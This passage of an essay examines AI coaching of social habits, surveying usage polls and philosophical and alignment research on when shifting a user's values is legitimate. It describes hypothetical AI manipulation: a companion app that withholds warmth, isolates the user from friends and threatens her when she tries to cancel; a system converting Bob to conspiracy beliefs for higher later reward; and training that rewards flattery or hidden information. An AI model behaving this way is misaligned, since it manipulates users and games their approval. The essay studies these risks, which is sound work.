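# AI coaching of social habits, and when influence on a person's character is legitimate

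## What AI social coaching is and what it can change

AI social coaching means using an AI system for help in dealing with other people. Someone might ask a chatbot to soften an awkward email, guess what a date meant by a two-word text, advise on whether to apologise after a quarrel, or play their boss so they can rehearse a hard conversation. Much of this happens in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Some of it happens in email programs and dating apps, which show suggestions where people write.

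Friends, parents and etiquette books have long given this kind of help. An AI assistant differs mainly in being available at any hour, for any message, so a person can rely on it far more often than on a friend. Taking its advice every day may change how someone writes and speaks without it, and in time what they want to be like. Some of these changes would be welcome and others would look more like manipulation, but it is hard to say what separates them.

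### Four uses

Smart replies leave the least for the user to do. A smart reply is a short machine-written answer that a messaging or email program suggests and the user can send with one tap. In 2020, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described how Gmail might show "Sounds good!", "See you then!" and "Tuesday works for me!" under an email proposing a meeting time. Without asking for help or writing anything, the user reads the email and picks an answer. Ideally they also check whether any of the three is what they would have said, but that check is easy to skip.

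Drafting and polishing start from a request. The user supplies the purpose and the facts (I forgot her birthday, I feel bad, I don't want to make a drama of it) and the assistant produces the wording. Users differ in how much of the writing they do themselves. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) reports a poll of 1,082 American adult citizens. Among those who write with AI, 45% had used it to reword particular sentences or phrases and 32% to revise whole documents or messages. 22% had let it write entire texts that they then edited and sent, and 14% had sent entire texts unedited. About four in ten respondents write with AI at all, so around 6% of adults have sent unedited AI texts. Respondents could choose several answers, and the poll covered work reports as well as notes to friends, so it doesn't show how people treat personal messages in particular.

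Someone who asks for advice gets an interpretation of the situation and perhaps a plan, but still has to act on it. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report on a national poll, quotes a respondent who had asked a chatbot how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson. A chatbot can suggest topics and an approach, but the grandparent has to judge whether the advice suits this child, whom the chatbot has never interacted with, and then decide what to say and when.

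In rehearsal, the chatbot plays the other person. The user comes up with all their own lines, sees how the simulated partner reacts, and may get comments. They then have the real conversation without the chatbot, with someone who may react quite differently.

Communication researchers distinguish two kinds of use. AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI acts for the communicator "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages", according to a widely used definition by the communication scholar Jeff Hancock and colleagues. It includes smart replies and drafts. In AI-guided communication, people ask an AI what to say or how to handle someone, then write or speak for themselves. Wan and Hwang (2026) also include rehearsal in this second category in *From Content to Strategy*. Their interviewees tended to want finished wording for work and guidance for family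 and partners.

The same chatbot can coach a person or write for them, so how much thinking the person does depends on how they use it. In ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026), Logan Ury, who directs relationship science at the dating app Hinge, says that AI should be a dater's wingman rather than a ghostwriter, so that the match meets the same person who wrote the messages. The investor Matt Shumer goes further in the same article and suggests telling the chatbot to withhold the answer and help the user work it out.

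### How many people do this

In recent polls, roughly a tenth to a quarter of American adults said they take personal questions to AI, depending on the wording. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% use chatbots and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. Verasight's *AI Adoption in 2026* (2026), based on a December 2025 poll of 2,000 adults, found that 11% use AI for relationship and family advice. The highest figure is from YouGov, where 25% said they had at some time asked AI for advice on "a personal matter", which could also include money or a career. Half said they had not and would not consider it.

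Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, report an Elon University poll that looked more closely at dealings with other people, though only among a selected group. They screened about 4,000 adult internet users and found that 27% had used a chatbot in the past six months for a social or emotional purpose or simply for amusement. Of that group, 38% had asked for advice on matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices, or about 10% of all adult internet users. The share was 43% among those under 45 and 30% among those older. Rehearsal was less common, with 17% of the group having role-played situations they might face, or about 5% of adult internet users. In response to a separate statement, 53% of the group agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about 14% of adult internet users.

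Estimates of how many people use AI for drafting vary more. Verasight reports that 45% use AI to write or edit personal messages, emails or social media posts, while only 20% of YouGov's respondents had ever had AI write an email to someone. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since Verasight's figure includes light editing and public posts. It is also unclear from Verasight's summary whether the 45% refers to all adults or only to those who use AI.

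Relationships are a small share of what people talk about with these systems. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite a 2025 study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Among the ChatGPT users they recruited, the share was 3.2% of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's summary of its 2025 study, calls self-expression a niche activity and classes three-quarters of conversations as practical guidance, information or writing. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined roughly 639,000 conversations and found that about 6% sought personal guidance. It classed 12% of those as about relationships, which is about 0.7% of the total, or some 4,500 conversations.

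These shares probably understate coaching. A request to soften a text to one's brother may well be classified as "writing", and Anthropic counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. The small shares are also consistent with the polls. Someone who asks forty questions about spreadsheets and one about a divorce adds very little to the count of advice messages, but a poll would still count them among the people who have sought advice. The divorce question may also matter more to them than all the others.

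None of this shows that anybody changed, and Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot reveal whether Claude changed anyone's mind. When Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users how the technology affects their relationships with other people, 72% said it neither helps nor hurts, 13% said it helps and 15% said it hurts. But four-fifths of those users never go to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, so the results mostly reflect people who use chatbots for other things.

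### The message, the habit and the character

Maya, a hypothetical engineer, is blunt. Her messages to her sister, such as "You'd have the money if you hadn't bought the car," are short, accurate and hurtful. She starts asking an AI assistant for help before she writes, does so every day for a year, and becomes tactful.

"Becomes tactful" could mean several things. At the least, it means that Maya's messages have changed. This can happen on the first day, because the assistant can rewrite the line about the car before she has learned anything. Evidence of this change is the easiest to collect, since researchers can compare texts that people write with and without AI, as the early experiments on smart replies did.

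A social habit is a settled way of dealing with people, such as apologising early or giving advice unasked. Maya's habit has changed if she now lets her sister finish a story before pointing out the mistake in it, including on the phone or at dinner, where she has no assistant to help her. She could send perfect messages for a year with an assistant's help without changing this habit, and it could even get worse if she has stopped practising.

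Character is what a person cares about and is disposed to do. Suppose that Maya now pauses before she speaks, but still thinks her sister is oversensitive and regards pausing as a burden of dealing with her. She has a new habit, but still cares about the same things. Suppose instead that she has come to care about not hurting her sister, and would look for a kinder way of putting things even if nobody had taught her to pause. That change is deeper, and would probably spread to people and situations she never discussed with the assistant. Character can also change before habits do, since many people care a good deal about not hurting others and still do it.

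A study showing that AI coaching changed people's messages doesn't establish that it changed their habits, and even a change in habits wouldn't show what those people now care about.

Researchers often express the size of a change as the effect size *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose that judges rate the tact of messages from 0 to 10. People with a coach average 6.5, people without one average 6.0, and the standard deviation is 2. Then

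*d* = (6.5 − 6.0) / 2 = 0.25.

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.8 the figure is about 71%. As an example of a small effect, Zhao and colleagues had active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and some for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. (This figure comes from a statistical model rather than the simple formula, but it can be read in much the same way.) A small effect may still matter if it recurs in every message for years, or it may fade within a week, and we can't tell which from *d* alone.

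### Preferences about preferences

We need a few more terms to describe changes in what a person cares about. A person has a preference when they want one thing more than another. At the start of her year, Maya prefers being right to keeping the peace.

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to care less about approval. If Maya wishes that winning arguments with her sister mattered less to her, she has a meta-preference that her present preferences don't satisfy, and an assistant that helps her care less about winning is helping her change in a way she already wanted. If she has no such wish, and thinks of tact as a polite word for lying, the same help changes her in a way she didn't ask for.

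A preference-change preference is a preference about what may change one's preferences, such as argument but not flattery. Maya might be happy to change because the assistant showed her, message by message, how her words would read to someone who was already ashamed about money. She might object strongly to changing because it praised her each time she gave way. She could end the year wanting exactly what she had hoped to want, but because of a kind of influence she would have refused.

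### Four answers about Maya

There are four main views about what makes a change in someone's values or habits legitimate.

- The change in Maya is legitimate if she endorses it, which means that she gives it her considered approval, beforehand, afterwards or both.
- It is legitimate if it came about in the right way, for instance through honest reasons and not through flattery or concealment.
- It is legitimate if it leaves her abilities and her character in good order.
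- It is legitimate only if it also respects the people whom it affects, her sister first among them.

A favorable version of the story satisfies all four views. Maya is glad of the change, the assistant explained its suggestions honestly, she can now manage without it, and her sister enjoys her company. The views can disagree because each depends on a different fact, and any one of these facts can change without the others.

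If the assistant had flattered Maya into softness without her noticing, she would still be glad of the change, but the way the assistant brought it about was bad. In a second case, the assistant was scrupulously honest, but the service goes down for a week and Maya finds that she can't write three civil lines to her sister without it. She may not mind this any more than she minds being unable to do long division, but someone who judges the change by her abilities will mind it on her behalf. In a third case, Maya is honest, skilful and content, but her sister has a complaint, because she used to count on Maya for the truth about the car and now gets something gentler and less useful.

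## The view that the user's own approval decides

On the approval view, influence on someone's character is legitimate if the person wanted it and still stands by it afterwards. Suppose Maya asks an assistant to help her become more tactful, and a year later she is glad of the change. Anyone who calls the change illegitimate has to explain why their judgment should override hers. She will live with the result, she knows far more about her life than an outsider does, and there is no expert answer to how blunt a person should be.

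This view fits much of what people already accept. They see therapists, join religious orders and move abroad partly because they want to change, so a rule against influencing people would forbid things they have good reason to want. The view also suits a product whose users disagree about how to live. The same assistant can help one user who wants to apologise less and another who wants to apologise more, without its developer having to decide how much people should apologise.

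### Wanting to want something

Approval has to mean more than wanting, because people often want things they wish they didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory on this in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguishing first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires.

Frankfurt compares drug addicts who have the same craving. The unwilling addict also wants to stay off the drug, and wants that desire to be the one that moves him, but the craving is stronger. The willing addict is happy to be moved by the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. Both take the drug, but only the willing addict acts on a desire that he identifies with.

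If Frankfurt is right, a developer can't infer users' approval from their usage. Usage logs would look the same for two people who ask an assistant to write every difficult message, even if one does so contentedly and the other wishes each time that she had written it herself.

Gary Watson, another philosopher, objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and asked why it should have special authority. Maya might have picked up her wish to be less combative from a boss who hated arguments, and her bluntness might be the trait she would defend if pressed. Frankfurt replied in later work that a person can settle the matter by identifying with a desire wholeheartedly, without further doubts. He also held that it doesn't matter how the person came to have their desires. That is harder to accept if the same AI system could supply both the desire and the wholeheartedness.

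### Meta-preferences and the means of change

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, applied these ideas to AI. They argue that any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences, which are closely related to Frankfurt's second-order desires. Asking what people would want under ideal conditions, with full information, no pressure and plenty of time, doesn't remove this need, because the choice of those conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people think their truest preferences show when they are emotional. Maya, for example, may feel that what she blurts out to her sister is closer to what she believes than a draft she has revised for an hour.

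Franklin and colleagues say, however, that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Maya faintly wishes she were gentler but loves a good argument, her approval is divided before any assistant gets involved.

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Ashton and Franklin criticise a group of engineering proposals for systems that recommend films, songs or posts. Several of these proposals try to remove the system's incentive to shift users' preferences, or penalise it for shifting them away from some "natural" path. Ashton and Franklin object that some shifts are welcome. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on a whole cuisine. A system that prevented every shift would leave that person still disliking mushrooms.

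Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should predict how a recommendation would change the user and ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers before they watch. A coach might tell Maya that people who use its rewrites for months tend to argue less, and ask whether she wants that. This would work only if the developer could predict such effects. They also admit that a system could get around the safeguard by changing the user's meta-preferences first. An assistant could persuade Maya over several months that arguing is childish, and then get her permission to make her argue less.

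Preference-change preferences help with part of this problem, because Maya's objection to flattery would count against an assistant that used it. But if she doesn't mind flattery, someone who judges the influence by her approval alone has no grounds to object.

Coaching also rarely offers a moment to ask the user whether she wants the overall change. Maya approves softened messages one at a time, and by December she has approved several hundred without considering whether to become a different sort of person. Franklin and colleagues point out that behaviour often comes before a preference and helps to create it. Maya may come to like tact because she has been acting tactfully, and her approval of each message would then be little evidence of whether she wanted the overall change.

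### The change alters the judge

The main difficulty for the approval view is that the influence has already changed the person who approves of it afterwards. The best-known treatment of this difficulty is *Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul. It discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. In her thought experiment, you can become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so say that they love it and would never go back. But they love it partly because they are now vampires. You can't work out beforehand what the life would be worth to you, and their testimony reflects preferences you don't have. Paul suggests that such a choice may have to rest on whether you want to discover who you would become.

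Becoming tactful is a much smaller change than becoming a parent. Maya knows tactful people and has probably been tactful herself on occasion, so she can partly imagine it. But the testimony of satisfied long-term users is still a problem, because the coach may have changed them, including how satisfied they are with being coached.

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein examined the policy side of the problem in 2019. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler had defended nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out. They held that a good nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein noted that this standard becomes ambiguous when the nudge changes the preferences by which people judge. Someone might oppose the change beforehand and approve of it afterwards, or she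 might be glad of whichever outcome she got. If Maya would be equally content after a year of coaching in tact or a year of coaching in plain speaking, both kinds of coaching meet the standard, and the designer's choice determines which character she develops.

The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can work towards values they don't yet fully grasp, but her argument focuses on how someone changes. A defender of the approval view still has to say whether a person's earlier or later judgment counts when the two conflict.

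### Weighing one self against another

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher and decision theorist Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person's past, present and future selves all count when she evaluates an option. She takes a weighted average of how good the option is according to each self's values.

Leave the past out for now. Maya currently rates staying blunt at 7 and being tactful at 4. Once changed, she would rate being tactful at 8. If she doesn't change, she will go on rating bluntness at 7. Let *w* be the weight of her present self, between 0 and 1, and let her future self have the rest. Then

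value of changing = 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

value of staying blunt = 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7.

Changing scores higher than staying the same when 8 − 4*w* is greater than 7, so *w* must be below 0.25. This means her future self has to count more than three times as much as her present self. At equal weights, changing scores only 6, so she should stay as she is.

The ratings don't determine what *w* should be. One could weight each self by how long it lasts. If Maya expects a year of changing and then forty years of being tactful, her present self gets a weight of about 0.02, and changing comes out well ahead. But it would also come out ahead if she ended up rating tact at only 7.2, however much she dislikes the idea now. Weights like these would justify almost any change that leaves people slightly more contented for a long time.

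Another possibility is to give more weight to the approval of future selves who have more in common with the present one. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people may reasonably care less about a future self with whom they share few memories, aims and traits. Weighting approval this way makes drastic changes harder to justify than small ones. That seems a sensible protection against a machine that could remake someone, but it protects less well against a long series of small changes.

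If being the one who decides gave Maya's present self all the weight, Maya at twenty could have claimed the same authority, and Maya today doesn't feel bound by what she wanted then. She may still feel that she owes her younger self something. Suppose that at twenty she worked hard to stop being a pushover, and would have rated bluntness 9 and tact 2. With weights of 0.1 for the past, 0.2 for the present and 0.7 for the future, becoming more tactful scores 6.6 and staying blunt scores 7.2. Without the past self, weights of 0.2 for the present and 0.8 for the future would have favoured the change, by 7.2 to 7.

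The calculation also assumes that an 8 from tactful Maya means the same as an 8 from blunt Maya. If tactful people give more generous ratings, and tactful Maya's 8 is really a 7, then changing can't come out better at any weight above zero. I see no neutral way to settle this, since only Maya could compare the two scales from the inside, and she would be doing so as either the blunt Maya or the tactful one.

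### An AI system that can move the ratings

If Maya were deciding alone, the 8 would be a forecast of how she would later rate the change. An assistant that talks to her every day could raise that rating. If it also made her proud of her tact, so that she came to rate the change 10, changing would be favored at any *w* below 0.5. The more an assistant can shape how people feel about a change afterwards, the easier it becomes to justify the change by their later approval.

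Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods for training AI systems represent what a person wants as a single fixed reward function, which gives each action in each situation a score. Carroll and colleagues let this function depend on the person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the AI's actions can change. A policy, meaning a rule for what the AI does in each situation, may then be the best one according to the person's reward function in one state of mind and a terrible one according to their reward function in another. If no policy is best for every state of mind the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

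In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content. Bob doesn't want it, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who does want it, and each later exposure scores 100. If the AI maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, the best policy over three or more steps is to convert him. If it maximises what he wanted at the start, it leaves him alone. But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, this second objective leads the AI to keep him that way, and to pull him back if he loses interest.

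Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in whose verdict counts.

| Whose verdict the AI serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It can pay to change the person early so that later scores are higher |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the final self approves |
| The person's at the start | The AI may lock in old values, or serve them at the later self's expense |
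| The verdicts the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on that path |
| The person's at each moment, with no effect allowed on how preferences develop | Often the AI can do nothing |
| The person's at the next step only | Quick influence, such as clickbait, can still pay |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to decide what the person should want |
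| All selves the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the AI | One dissenting self can block the help |

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most demanding version of the approval view. The AI may influence a person only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI. An assistant that corrects Maya's spelling would probably pass, but one that makes her tactful would fail because her present self rates that result 4 and having no AI 7. The rule protects her from changes she doesn't want, but it would also rule out changes that people are later deeply grateful for.

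Carroll and colleagues also point out that the scores may not contain enough information to decide whether the influence is legitimate. Suppose that Bob is a child, and the AI gives him piano lessons that he hates at first but later wouldn't want to give up. The scores could be identical to those in the conspiracy case, yet many people would approve of the lessons and object to the conspiracy content. The cases must then differ in something other than who approves and when. I think this is the most serious problem for the approval view. A defender could reply that the scores leave out meta-preferences, and Carroll and colleagues agree that their model can't express these directly. But the child may have no wish to become musical, so adding meta-preferences wouldn't always separate the two cases.

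The problem already arises in ordinary chatbots. Developers commonly train them on people's judgments of answers they have just read, which Carroll and colleagues liken to serving the self at the end. This training can reward answers that win approval by flattering people or hiding information from them.

### Doubts about preferences as the target

Carroll, Franklin and Ashton, who worked on these papers, later joined Zhi-Xuan in a broader critique, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are the wrong target for an AI assistant, because people construct them from their values and reasons. If Maya prefers a gentle message because she cares about her sister, an assistant should understand and respect that care, and treat the preference only as evidence of it.

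Some preference changes are easy to handle. If Maya learns that her sister cries after their phone calls and begins to prefer gentler words, her new preference is better informed than the old one. An assistant could try to serve the preferences she would have if she knew more. But Maya might instead drift into liking a quiet life, or decide to value peace more than candour, and then neither preference is better informed. People also adapt to what is available to them, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum stressed in their work on poverty and oppression. Someone who can no longer manage a quarrel without an assistant may become content with that, but her contentment would be weak evidence that the dependence was good for her.

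Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that weighing selves is the right approach. Besides the problem of finding the weights, this approach treats a life as a series of separate judges, when a single person has to work out how to live.

The paper's alternative is the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user choose with good information and doesn't try to optimise their life. It lets their values grow through reflection, exploration or even drift, without manipulating them, and it considers other people too. The paper leaves the exact standards to be agreed on by those in society with a stake in them, so approval still matters, but as agreement on rules for everyone. One advantage over asking each user afterwards is that people can agree on the rules before an assistant has had much chance to influence them, though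 a public that uses these assistants every day will soon be influenced by them.

### What developers have written down

Developers have adopted parts of the approval view, usually alongside other standards. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. On dependence, they write, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Their example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in the person's interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

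The constitution also includes consent in its definition of deception, which is creating a false belief that a person hasn't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. But it defines manipulation as using illegitimate means that bypass someone's rational agency, with no exception for people who are pleased with the outcome. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing and to draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. They treat flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, and moralising as disrespectful. The user's approval therefore matters more in deciding whether reliance is acceptable than in deciding whether persuasion is.

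OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The version of 29 October 2026, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values, one of them human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which goes beyond doing what they approve of. The new version also adds a default on supporting human agency and guidance on how models should use past conversations and stored memories to understand what someone wants. In versions from 2025, OpenAI had already told models not to steer users through psychological manipulation and not to encourage emotional reliance at the expense of real-world ties. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the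 old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

These documents describe the companies' aims. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

"Would endorse on reflection" is also harder to apply to a quarrel than to code. The model has to predict what the user would think, and the answer may depend on when she thinks about it. Suppose Maya tells Claude in January that she wants to learn to write kinder messages herself. In June she is tired and asks only for the finished text, as she has every day for weeks. The constitution's passage on reliance supports teaching her, because she once said she wanted to improve. But under the constitution,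 Claude should also respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life, and asking only for the text is such a decision. Claude has to judge whether she has changed her mind or just slipped, and its own help over the past five months may be part of the reason she no longer wants to learn.

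## The view that the way the change comes about decides

On the process view, a change in someone's character is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the person ends up valuing. People often judge governments this way, holding that a government's right to govern depends on whether it won a fair election, not on how good its policies are. On this view, Maya's case depends on what the assistant did during the year and how much say she had in it.

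The view offers a way to distinguish cases that approval can't, such as Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories and the child's piano lessons, which may differ in how the change came about. A developer or regulator can also examine a process while it is going on, for example by checking whether an assistant flatters its users, whereas Maya's considered approval may take years to form.

The best argument for the view is that everyone involved might be wrong, since neither Maya nor the developer knows how blunt she should be. If Maya can question the change and back out of it, she can correct a mistake, whereas a change she couldn't have stopped turns out well partly by luck.

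### Three ways to love jazz, and three ways to learn tact

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann defends a process view in her essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones, so an assistant would also be wrong to hold Maya to her January opinions. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how far the person determines the change herself and how far she can slow, stop or redirect it.

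Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively until the music begins to move him. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular interest in jazz, but a recommender system keeps showing them videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

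Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change, the company's commercial interests shaped what Finley saw, and such feeds can encourage compulsive use. All three end up loving jazz, so these judgments can't depend on whether loving it is good.

Maya could learn tact from an AI in the same three ways.

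- She suspects that a gentle colleague understands something about people that she doesn't. She asks an assistant why her line about the car would hurt, writes her own versions and disputes its comments. Some weeks she doesn't open it.
- A companion app is affectionate when she gives way and cold when she doesn't. It tells her that her outspoken friends are bad for her. When she tries to cancel, it warns her that she will go back to hurting people.
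- Her messaging program lists the softest reply first, because users tap it most often. She never thinks about tact. She taps the soft replies, then starts to write like them, and eventually finds blunt people unpleasant.

The third case is the hardest to judge. Maya could turn off the suggestions in ten seconds, so in one sense she can stop the change whenever she likes, but she hasn't noticed it and so has no reason to look for the setting. The developer could bring her case closer to Daniel's by showing her, after a few months, how her messages have changed and asking whether she wants different suggestions.

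### Working towards a value one doesn't yet hold

If Daniel doesn't yet value jazz, it is unclear what reason he has to spend his evenings on it. He might do it to please a friend, but then he is acting on a value he already has. If none of his present values supports the effort, acquiring the new value looks like something that happens to him rather than something he does.

Agnes Callard addresses this puzzle in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) by distinguishing aspiration from self-cultivation. Self-cultivators change themselves to serve values they already hold. For example, Callard stopped being a vegetarian after visiting relatives in Hungary because she valued being a good guest, and she knew beforehand what she would gain. Aspirants try to acquire a new value. When Callard began a doctorate in classics, she could see that there was something good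 in that life but couldn't say what. She began to grasp it only after much translating and memorising.

Callard calls an aspirant's reasons proleptic, which roughly means anticipatory. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) explains that people who act on such reasons know their appreciation of a value is defective and feel a need to improve it. Their reasons combine something that appeals to them now with a value they hope to understand later. Maya may begin by wanting a quieter Christmas. If that is all she wants, tact is only a means to it, and she is cultivating herself. If she also suspects that her sister's feelings matter in a way she keeps missing, and wants to learn to see it, she is aspiring.

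This makes the change less of a leap than the choice to become a vampire in L. A. Paul's thought experiment. Maya can take a small step for reasons she half understands, and what she learns from it gives her a better reason to take the next step, or a reason to stop. She doesn't have to choose in January between two complete sets of values.

Callard's account of teaching suggests how a coach could help. On what she calls the parental model, the teacher knows what is good for the student, and the student doesn't have to. On the consumer model, the student already knows what she wants and buys it. Callard thinks neither fits adult students, who don't yet know what they want from an education but have to find out for themselves. Her own best teacher would reply "Another sentence" after listening closely to a student's answer.

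An assistant could treat Maya as a child by quietly softening her messages, or as a customer by writing finished texts on request. A coach more like Callard's teacher would ask what she wants her sister to understand, wait for her attempt, and ask again. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) recommends designing AI systems this way, so that they help users inquire but leave the judgment to the users. He fears that people will otherwise drift into "autocomplete for life", where the priorities guiding their choices come less and less from themselves.

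Aspirants are also easy to exploit. Callard describes them as needy, unsure how well they grasp the value they are pursuing, and sensitive to other people's assessments. Elsa may have joined the cult with the same vague sense as Daniel that she was missing something, and she might sincerely describe her years there as growth. Callard shows that a person can be responsible for her own change in values, but a process view also needs an account of which kinds of influence take that responsibility away.

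### What makes influence manipulative

On the best-known account, manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. This separates manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes every acceptable alternative.

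Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that people can manipulate each other openly. When a mother says "after everything I've done for you", her son may know exactly what she is doing and still give in. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar also hold that manipulation need not be hidden. Something else must then distinguish it from persuasion and coercion, and Klenk proposes carelessness. Manipulators, like the mother, want to produce an effect and will use whatever works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do what they want.

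To compare these accounts, suppose that three assistants all lead Maya towards softer messages.

The first assistant tells her that it will praise her whenever she softens a message, and then calls her wise and generous each time. If manipulation has to be hidden, this is manipulation only if she doesn't realise how well the praise works on her. Benn and Lazar's position allows it to count as manipulation even if she does realise this, and Klenk's account explains why it would. The assistant praises her whether or not softening was a good idea, so she can't learn from the praise whether she had reason to do it, as she could if it praised only the messages that deserved it.

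The second assistant always suggests the warmer wording. Maya sees every suggestion but may not notice that it never offers a blunt one. This is hidden influence if she couldn't easily discover the slant and it exploits a weakness, such as a habit of taking the first option. The developer could then fix this by disclosing the slant, although experiments on forewarning cast doubt on how much disclosure helps. For Klenk, it matters why the warm wording comes first. If the developer put it there because users tap it more, the choice had nothing to do with Maya's reasons, and disclosure doesn't change that. If the developer put it there because readers often mistake short messages for angry ones, and explains this to Maya, she has a reason she can consider.

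The developer might reply that some wording has to come first. Cass Sunstein defends nudges similarly, arguing that people always choose within some arrangement of options. Koralus answers that an arrangement can arise without anyone designing it to steer people, and that many arrangements lead to roughly the same choices. A messaging program could also show a blunt, a neutral and a warm reply side by side, in varying order.

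The third assistant argues its case by pointing out that Maya's sister already knows about the car, so the sentence would hurt her without telling her anything new. All three accounts allow this if the argument is honest. It is harder to judge if the assistant has learned which arguments work on Maya. Perhaps it often mentions what their late mother would have wanted, because Maya always gives in to that. Everything it says may be true and relevant, but she can't see how it chose what to say.

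An AI system may not care about anything, so it is unclear how it could be careless in Klenk's sense. A tester could still get evidence from its behaviour, for example by telling the assistant that Maya's sister has asked for complete bluntness about money. If the assistant keeps arguing for softer wording just as confidently, its arguments probably don't depend on Maya's reasons.

Klenk's account gives the most convincing answers in these cases, especially about open flattery. But it is harder to apply than the hidden-influence account, because it requires knowing why a developer or system chose a method, and users can rarely find that out.

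### Parents, teachers and colleagues

Parents and teachers shape children's characters without their consent, and most people think they should. If a change is legitimate only when the person controls it, an ordinary upbringing seems illegitimate.

Callard accepts the parental model for young children, who can't yet direct their own education, but thinks it becomes disrespectful by the time they reach college. Maya is an adult, and asking for help with a text doesn't give a software company a parent's authority over her. A parent's methods also matter, since explaining to a boy why his joke hurt his cousin is better than humiliating him until he stops joking.

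This reply creates a problem for the process view. A four-year-old has little control over his upbringing, so control can't be what makes a good upbringing legitimate. Its legitimacy must depend partly on what it gives him, such as the ability to question it later. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and says she still wants to test it on parenting and education.

Adults also pick up values without choosing to. Someone who joins a new company may care much more about punctuality a year later. If that is acceptable, it isn't obvious why a messaging program shouldn't make Maya gentler. One difference is that colleagues disagree with each other, and she influences them too. A program may push her and millions of other people in the same direction every day. Benn and Lazar think the main problem with automated influence is this kind of power over a whole society, more than any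 single interaction.

### A voluntary start can lead anywhere

Suppose Maya signs up in January to become slightly gentler. By March she is gentler and agrees to go a little further. By December she can't refuse her sister a loan. Nobody deceived or forced her, and she agreed to every step, so the change seems legitimate on the process view, even though the result would have appalled her in January.

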